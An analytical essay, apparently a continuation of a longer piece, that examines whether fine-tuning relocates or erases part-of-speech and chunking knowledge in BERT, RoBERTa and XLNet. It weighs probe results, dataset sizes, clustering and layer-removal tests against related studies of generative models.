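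According to the pseudocode in the 2023 article, the probe has a bias, a constant that it adds to the score of each tag whatever the word. It could tag every word NN, and score about 14 per cent, if it gave NN the largest bias and every neuron a weight of zero. Training should find a solution at least this good. A lower result suggests that training failed for this probe or that the number comes from some other procedure.

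One candidate is the zeroing test, where very low scores are normal even before fine-tuning. But the 2023 article describes all the figures in this table as results of retraining.

The regularisation could also have lowered the scores. The 2021 paper lists one pair of penalties for each model and linguistic task, for example λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01 for XLNet on POS tagging, and no separate pairs for the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning shrinks a neuron's values, the probe needs a larger weight for that neuron, which the penalties may discourage. The probe might then fail to use information that is still available. This could account for scores such as 35.22 and 41.13, but not for a score below the share of the most common tag.

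The 10.39 figure is therefore a poor measure of how much grammatical information is left in those neurons. The general pattern does not depend on it, since XLNet's bottom neurons also do badly after fine-tuning on SST-2 and MNLI, and the single-layer probes show the same trend.

### Differences between the two papers

For chunking, the two papers disagree about how far the bottom neurons fall. Both use the bottom 10 per cent:

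| Fine-tuned on | RoBERTa, 2021 | RoBERTa, 2023 | XLNet, 2021 | XLNet, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 92.5 | 92.11 | 92.3 | 92.35 |
| RTE | 88.2 | 90.91 | 84.7 | 89.98 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.90 | 72.4 | 88.00 |
| STS-B | 79.7 | 88.89 | 83.8 | 89.93 |
| SST-2 | 60.7 | 82.86 | 39.7 | 80.34 |
| QNLI | 82.2 | 90.71 | 33.3 | 79.37 |
| MNLI | 82.1 | 89.53 | 44.5 | 85.02 |

XLNet loses 59 points on chunking after QNLI in the 2021 version, but only 13 in the 2023 version. The baselines and XLNet's figures for POS and semantic tagging are nearly the same in both papers, so the group seems to have replaced the chunking results specifically. The 2023 article does not mention the change. If the later numbers are right, the bottom neurons of every fine-tuned model still support at least 79 per cent accuracy on chunking, and "collapse" fits only the other two linguistic tasks.

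A second discrepancy looks like a copying error. For semantic tagging, the 2021 paper gives pre-trained XLNet 96.5 per cent with the top neurons and 91.2 with the bottom ones, the same figures it gives for POS tagging. Another table in that paper has 92.62 for XLNet's top neurons on semantic tagging, and the 2023 article has 92.72 for the top and 88.80 for the bottom. In the 2021 table alone, the top neurons appear to lose 5.1 points after fine-tuning on QNLI, but the corrected loss is 1.3.

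### Where the salient neurons are after fine-tuning

Durrani and colleagues also counted how many of the top neurons come from each layer before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, more of them come from the lower layers of RoBERTa and XLNet and fewer from the higher layers. The change is most striking for chunking, in RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2 and XLNet fine-tuned on QNLI. BERT shows no such shift, and its salient neurons remain spread across the network.

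The abstract of the 2023 article states that salient linguistic neurons "are relocated from higher to lower layers during transfer learning" without mentioning that BERT is an exception, although the introduction and the section on fine-tuning both do. On the group's evidence, the statement holds for two of the three models.

If the group used the same set sizes as in its accuracy tests, the counts add up to a fixed total, so each additional salient neuron in a low layer means one fewer in another layer.

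The two most striking shifts occur in the models whose bottom neurons score lowest. This may be because the neurons at the end of the new rankings come mostly from the upper layers, where single-layer probes also do badly. If so, the layer probes, the bottom neurons and the neuron counts would all reflect the same change, and their agreement would be weaker support than three independent results. This is a guess, since neither paper gives the positions of the bottom neurons.

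### Do some GLUE tasks need more linguistic knowledge?

The upper layers preserve linguistic information better after fine-tuning on STS-B, RTE and MRPC than on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. In 2021 Durrani and colleagues took this to mean that linguistic phenomena are more important for the first three tasks. This assumes that a model retains linguistic information because its task requires it. They suggested combining probes with causal analysis in future work to find out which concepts the models use.

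The size of the training sets offers another explanation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, list 2,500 training examples for RTE, 3,700 for MRPC and 7,000 for STS-B, but 67,000 for SST-2, 105,000 for QNLI and 393,000 for MNLI. If "identical settings" included the same number of passes through the data, training on MNLI made about 157 times as many weight updates as training on RTE.

RTE and MNLI are especially useful to compare because both test whether one sentence follows from another, although MNLI also separates contradictions from unrelated sentences. It would be odd if linguistic knowledge were important for one and unnecessary for the other.

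Mehrafarin and colleagues directly tested the effect of the amount of training data. They cite the 2021 paper among studies that attribute changes in a model to the nature of the task and overlook how much data the task has. They fine-tuned BERT on five GLUE tasks, using either the full training set or a sample of it, and then probed the resulting models. One of the tasks was QQP, in which the model must decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. QQP has 364,000 training pairs.

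Layer 12 of the pre-trained model scored 83.2 per cent on detecting swapped words. The score fell to 54.1 after fine-tuning on all of QQP, but only to 77.5 after fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs. For MNLI, it fell to 63.7 with the full set, 74.4 with 7,000 examples and 76.8 with 2,500. The model also learned its task less well from the smaller samples. Its accuracy on MNLI was 83.2 per cent with all the data and 68.6 with 2,500 examples. So a model may keep its linguistic information partly because it has not learned the new task very well.

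A larger training set provides both more varied examples and more updates. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained one model on all of QQP for a single pass and another on 7,000 pairs for the same number of updates. At layer 12, the two models differed by only 0.1 points on swapped words. They concluded that the number of updates matters more than the variety of examples.

QQP and MRPC are both paraphrase tasks, but QQP is about a hundred times larger. They also trained BERT on the two tasks one after the other, in both orders. In each case, accuracy on swapped words stayed close to its level after training on QQP alone.

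These experiments support the idea that the nature of the fine-tuning task matters, as well as the size of its dataset. SST-2 has 18 times as many examples as MRPC, yet it lowered layer 12's score on swapped words by only 5.8 points, compared with 3.9 for MRPC. CoLA, a set of 8,500 sentences that annotators marked as grammatical or not, raised the score by 6.2 points. Fine-tuning on a task that requires attention to word order can therefore improve a probe's results.

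The group's own figures show the same limit. XLNet's bottom neurons do worst after fine-tuning on QNLI, although MNLI is almost four times as large, and RoBERTa's do worst after SST-2, the smallest of the three large tasks. On chunking in the 2023 article, RoBERTa's bottom neurons do slightly worse after STS-B than after QNLI or MNLI, so even the division of tasks into two groups is not perfect.

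Applying the dataset-size explanation to all six tasks is an inference, because Mehrafarin and colleagues studied only BERT, probed whole sentences instead of single words, and did not include RTE, STS-B or QNLI. Unlike linguistic need, though, dataset size accounts for the contrast between RTE and MNLI. Fine-tuning RoBERTa and XLNet on 2,500 examples from each of the six tasks, for the same number of updates, would show how much of the difference between tasks remains.

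## Does linguistic knowledge move to lower layers, or disappear from higher ones?

Most of the evidence suggests that higher layers lose linguistic information, or stop organising words by it, while lower layers stay much the same. There is little sign that lower layers gain any linguistic information. Durrani and colleagues called salient neurons "relocated" on the basis of neuron counts, but those counts could look the same even if no information moved between layers.

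### What "relocated" could mean

"Move" could describe three different changes. Lower layers might gain information about parts of speech. Higher layers might lose such information, leaving lower layers with a larger share of what remains. Or higher layers might keep it in a form that is harder for a probe to extract.

Counting salient neurons cannot separate a gain in the lower layers from a loss in the higher ones, because the group selects a fixed number of neurons. Suppose a model has two layers of four neurons, and a method picks the four neurons with the highest scores. Fine-tuning halves every score in the upper layer and leaves the lower layer alone:

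| | Scores in lower layer | Scores in upper layer | Picked from lower | Picked from upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| After | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 1 |

The lower layer's count rises from two to three, although nothing in that layer has changed. The effect could be stronger with LCA, because a new probe that detects less in the upper layer may also put more weight on the lower one.

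A gain in a lower layer should instead make a probe that reads only that layer more accurate. In RoBERTa and XLNet, no layer even reaches its baseline after fine-tuning. This is evidence against a gain but doesn't quite rule one out, because more neurons in a layer could come to carry the same information without raising the whole layer's accuracy. Training probes on small random groups of neurons from each lower layer, before and after fine-tuning, would settle this.

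The 2021 paper also varies in where it places the surviving information. The abstract places it in the lower layers, but the conclusion places it in the middle layers of RoBERTa and XLNet. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports that probing studies often find syntax most readable in the middle layers, though usually "stronger, rather than exclusive" there. If fine-tuning weakens only the top layers, most of the readable syntax would be expected to remain in the middle.

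### Small losses in BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on MNLI, SQuAD (marking the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage) and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically).

Their part-of-speech probe scored 97.53 before fine-tuning, and its score fell by 0.17 points after MNLI and 1.52 after SQuAD. Across their eight linguistic properties, the largest loss after either task was 2.90 points, for semantic roles (who did what to whom) after SQuAD. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so the MNLI loss on parts of speech could be chance. For comparison, a BERT with random weights scored 13.61 points below the pre-trained model.

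These probes give one score per model, so they don't show where a change took place. Merchant and colleagues compared the layers directly. They took 5,000 tokens, computed how similar each pair was in the pre-trained model and in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means both models arrange the tokens in the same way. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, representations stayed similar to the original model's up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply.

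Fine-tuning on dependency parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards, and probing results for sentence structure improved from about layer 5. So fine-tuning can add grammatical information fairly low in the network when the task is grammatical. None of the group's six GLUE tasks is of this kind.

The study by Merchant and colleagues broadly agrees with the 2021 result for BERT from Durrani and colleagues, since both found small losses and changes mainly near the top. They disagree about MNLI, which changed BERT least in Merchant and colleagues' comparison but made probe accuracy decline earliest in Durrani and colleagues' study. The two studies used different measures, and a layer can keep its overall arrangement of tokens while one property becomes slightly harder for a probe to extract.

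Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes a model more on text from the task than on other text. The MNLI model stayed much closer to the original on Wikipedia sentences than on MNLI's own sentence pairs. Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad measured part-of-speech information on the Penn Treebank, which is not the text of any GLUE task, so their probes may understate how much a model changes on the text of its own task.

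### Loss or a change of form?

If fine-tuning only swapped the roles of two neurons, a probe trained before the swap would fail, but a new probe would perform as well as the old one had. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) used this contrast in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* to distinguish a change in how information is encoded from a loss of information.

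They probed BERT for 34 semantic classes, such as organisation for "Apple" in "Apple stock rises" and food in "Apple juice is healthy". They then fine-tuned it on POS tagging, name recognition, SST-2 and MRPC. They tried the old probes on each fine-tuned model and also trained new ones.

The effect was largest after fine-tuning on POS tagging. At layer 11, the probes scored 0.835 out of 1 on the pre-trained model. On the fine-tuned model, the same probes scored 0.072 and retrained probes scored 0.735. Retraining thus recovered about 87 per cent of the drop. Most of the apparent loss was a change in how the knowledge was encoded, but new probes could not recover the remaining 0.1.

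Fine-tuning on the sentence tasks had less effect. New probes performed only very slightly worse after SST-2 and slightly better after MRPC. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because SST-2 and MRPC train the model through a single summary token, while POS tagging uses the output for every word.

Durrani and colleagues trained new probes on every fine-tuned model, so neurons swapping roles cannot explain the steep drops in RoBERTa and XLNet. But fine-tuning could have changed how the information is encoded in a way their linear probes cannot detect, and the penalties used to train those probes may hide more of it. Zhao and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, which can detect more complex patterns. Training a probe with a hidden layer and no penalties on XLNet's upper layers would show how much of the drop comes from lost information.

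### Clusters instead of probes

The group later tried a method without probes. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues sorted the word representations at each layer into 600 clusters of similar vectors. They counted a cluster as matching a part of speech if at least 95 per cent of its words were tagged as that part of speech. They did this for BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, a relative of BERT whose layers all share the same weights.

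The table gives the percentage of clusters across all layers that match a linguistic label before and after fine-tuning on SST-2. The paper leaves out one of ALBERT's figures.

| Model | POS | Semantic tags | Chunking | Supertagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.6 → 11.2 | 23.5 → 17.0 | 27.3 → 21.4 | 20.6 → 15.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 20.6 → 15.1 | 22.6 → 18.0 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 17.9 → 15.2 |
| ALBERT | 20.4 → not given | 27.3 → 5.3 | 32.6 → 8.2 | 25.6 → 4.1 |

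The total falls in every case, whereas it would stay about the same if knowledge only moved from higher to lower layers. The decline is concentrated in the top layers. After fine-tuning on SST-2, fewer than 5 per cent of clusters in BERT's final layers still match a part of speech, while the lower and middle layers keep their matching clusters. ALBERT loses far more, perhaps because its layers share weights, so fine-tuning can't change the upper layers alone.

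Clusters tied to sentiment appear in the upper layers. Some consist almost entirely of words from negative sentences. Putting a word from one of the most polarised clusters in front of a sentence reversed BERT's prediction in 41 to 45 per cent of trials. The model evidently responds to such words, but this does not prove that it relies on the clusters.

Durrani and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on POS tagging itself, which had the opposite effect. In the pre-trained model, at most 23 per cent of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning, over 80 per cent did in the final layers, with a peak of about 84 per cent. The upper layers therefore seem to reorganise around whatever the new task requires, rather than generally losing grammatical knowledge.

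### Does BERT retain its knowledge or not?

The clusters seem to contradict the earlier finding that BERT keeps its linguistic information in higher layers than the other models do. BERT loses more clusters than XLM-RoBERTa on all four properties in the table. The comparison is indirect, because XLM-RoBERTa is multilingual and the 2021 study did not include it, but BERT no longer looks unusually stable.

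However, the two methods measure different things. In a layer with two neurons, one might be 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs, and the other 0 for negative words and 1 for positive ones. If fine-tuning stretches the second neuron's range tenfold, positive and negative words end up much farther apart than nouns and verbs. Clustering then groups words by sentiment and mixes nouns with verbs, but a linear probe can still read the part of speech perfectly from the first neuron. BERT's upper layers may similarly keep information about parts of speech but no longer organise words by it.

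The choice of task and text may also contribute. SST-2 is one of the two fine-tuning tasks after which BERT's upper layers did worst in 2021. The clusters also come from SST-2's training sentences, where Merchant and colleagues would expect the largest changes. The 2022 paper presents its results as agreeing with both earlier studies that higher layers become task-specific and that linguistic knowledge declines in the final ones.

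The same paper contains the best evidence that knowledge moves to lower layers. When Durrani and colleagues matched XLM-RoBERTa's clusters before and after fine-tuning, some clusters from higher layers of the original model reappeared in lower layers of the fine-tuned one. The lower layers may have gained these clusters during fine-tuning. But clusters can recur in several layers of the same model, so the match shows movement only if it exceeds the overlap between those layers before fine-tuning. The clusters that reappeared also may not be grammatical, and the total share of grammatical clusters fell.

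### Removing layers

In 2021 Durrani and colleagues looked for a practical consequence of their findings. They removed either the top six or the bottom six layers of each model, keeping the embedding layer, and measured accuracy on three GLUE tasks. If RoBERTa and XLNet keep their linguistic knowledge mostly in the lower layers, they should suffer more than BERT when those layers are gone. The table shows the points lost relative to the full model:

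| Model | SST-2, top removed | SST-2, bottom removed | MNLI, top removed | MNLI, bottom removed | QNLI, top removed | QNLI, bottom removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.2 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| XLNet | 1.7 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 17.9 | 2.4 | 7.4 |

RoBERTa fits the prediction well. XLNet fits it on MNLI but not on QNLI, where it loses exactly as much as BERT. This QNLI result is a problem for the prediction because XLNet fine-tuned on QNLI is one of the group's two most striking examples of salient neurons shifting to lower layers.

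Even where the prediction holds, pruning cannot isolate linguistic knowledge. The lower layers also reassemble words from their pieces and combine each word with its context. Without them, layer 7 receives raw embeddings instead of the layer 6 output it was trained on. Removing the top six layers causes no such mismatch inside the network, because each remaining layer still gets its usual input. The mismatch may simply harm RoBERTa more than BERT.

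The layer-removal procedure comes from an earlier study led by Sajjad on dropping layers from pre-trained models. If Durrani and colleagues also removed the layers before fine-tuning, their test concerns where knowledge lies before fine-tuning and can't show whether fine-tuning moves it. A more specific experiment would erase only part-of-speech information from one layer of a fine-tuned model and measure the effect on the task.

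### Current generative models

Recent studies of generative models do not show grammar generally moving to lower layers. None of the studies below repeats the LCA comparison, and the open models they cover are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Unlike GLUE models, chat models still have to produce words after fine-tuning, so their upper layers probably still need to represent what kind of word comes next.

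The study most similar to the group's POS probes suggests the opposite. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) continued training Meta's Llama-3-8B to predict the next word in scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments, then trained linear probes to distinguish nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the models trained on unaltered sentences, accuracy hardly changed at layers 0 and 4 (down by 0.1 points or less) but rose by 1.23 points at layer 12 and 1.52 at layer 32, the last. Llama-3-8B already predicted words, so this training is a milder change than learning a classification task. The probe results are for the models before Iyer and Shani fine-tuned them on seven classification tasks.

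Training a model to follow instructions gives a less favourable result. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether models can work out who is to leave in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). They recorded the best accuracy that a linear probe achieved at any layer, before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Before | After |
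|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 93.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.6 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 60.4 | 66.7 |

The best score across all layers fell in four of the five models. It would have stayed the same if the information had moved intact to another layer. However, the test has only 48 items, so each is worth about two points, and in the smaller models the probe succeeded partly by recognising particular verbs.

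Lu and colleagues also copied internal states from one run of a model into another to find the layer where copying best corrects the answer. In base models this was the layer where the probe read the information best, but in instruction-tuned models it was about ten layers later. The one clear shift between layers in this study is therefore upwards, in where the model can use the information.

Other comparisons support the idea that later layers change most, with exceptions. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Google's Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two models produce similar activations at every depth on ordinary web text, but diverge in the later layers on instructions. This resembles what Merchant and colleagues saw in BERT. However, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026),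 which examines how Llama-3.1-8B comes to agree with a user's opinion, shows that some early components change greatly. The ten strongest early attention heads have an average effect of 0.116 in the tuned model, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces the components that make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages, using five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning largely preserved the similarity of these components across languages. This is some evidence that the mechanism remains stable, but the components could stay similar even if they all shifted to other layers.

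The group's comparison of the learned features of two Gemma models does not settle whether linguistic knowledge moves or disappears either. Boughorbel and colleagues found that the features gained in fine-tuning mostly concerned safety, a category that grew by 32.8 per cent, and their main findings are about such behaviour rather than grammar.

The clearest evidence on changes of form in these larger models comes from tests of factual knowledge. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the internal state for the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and word at a time, and mapped where this pushed the answer towards "true". The maps for the base and instruction-tuned models were almost identical, with correlations from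 0.98 to above 0.99.

Du and colleagues then copied states between the two models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned one, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base one. The tuned model could still use the old form of the knowledge but had also developed new ones. Nobody has yet reported the same test for parts of speech in RoBERTa or XLNet. It could show whether the upper layers can still use the grammatical information they had before fine-tuning.
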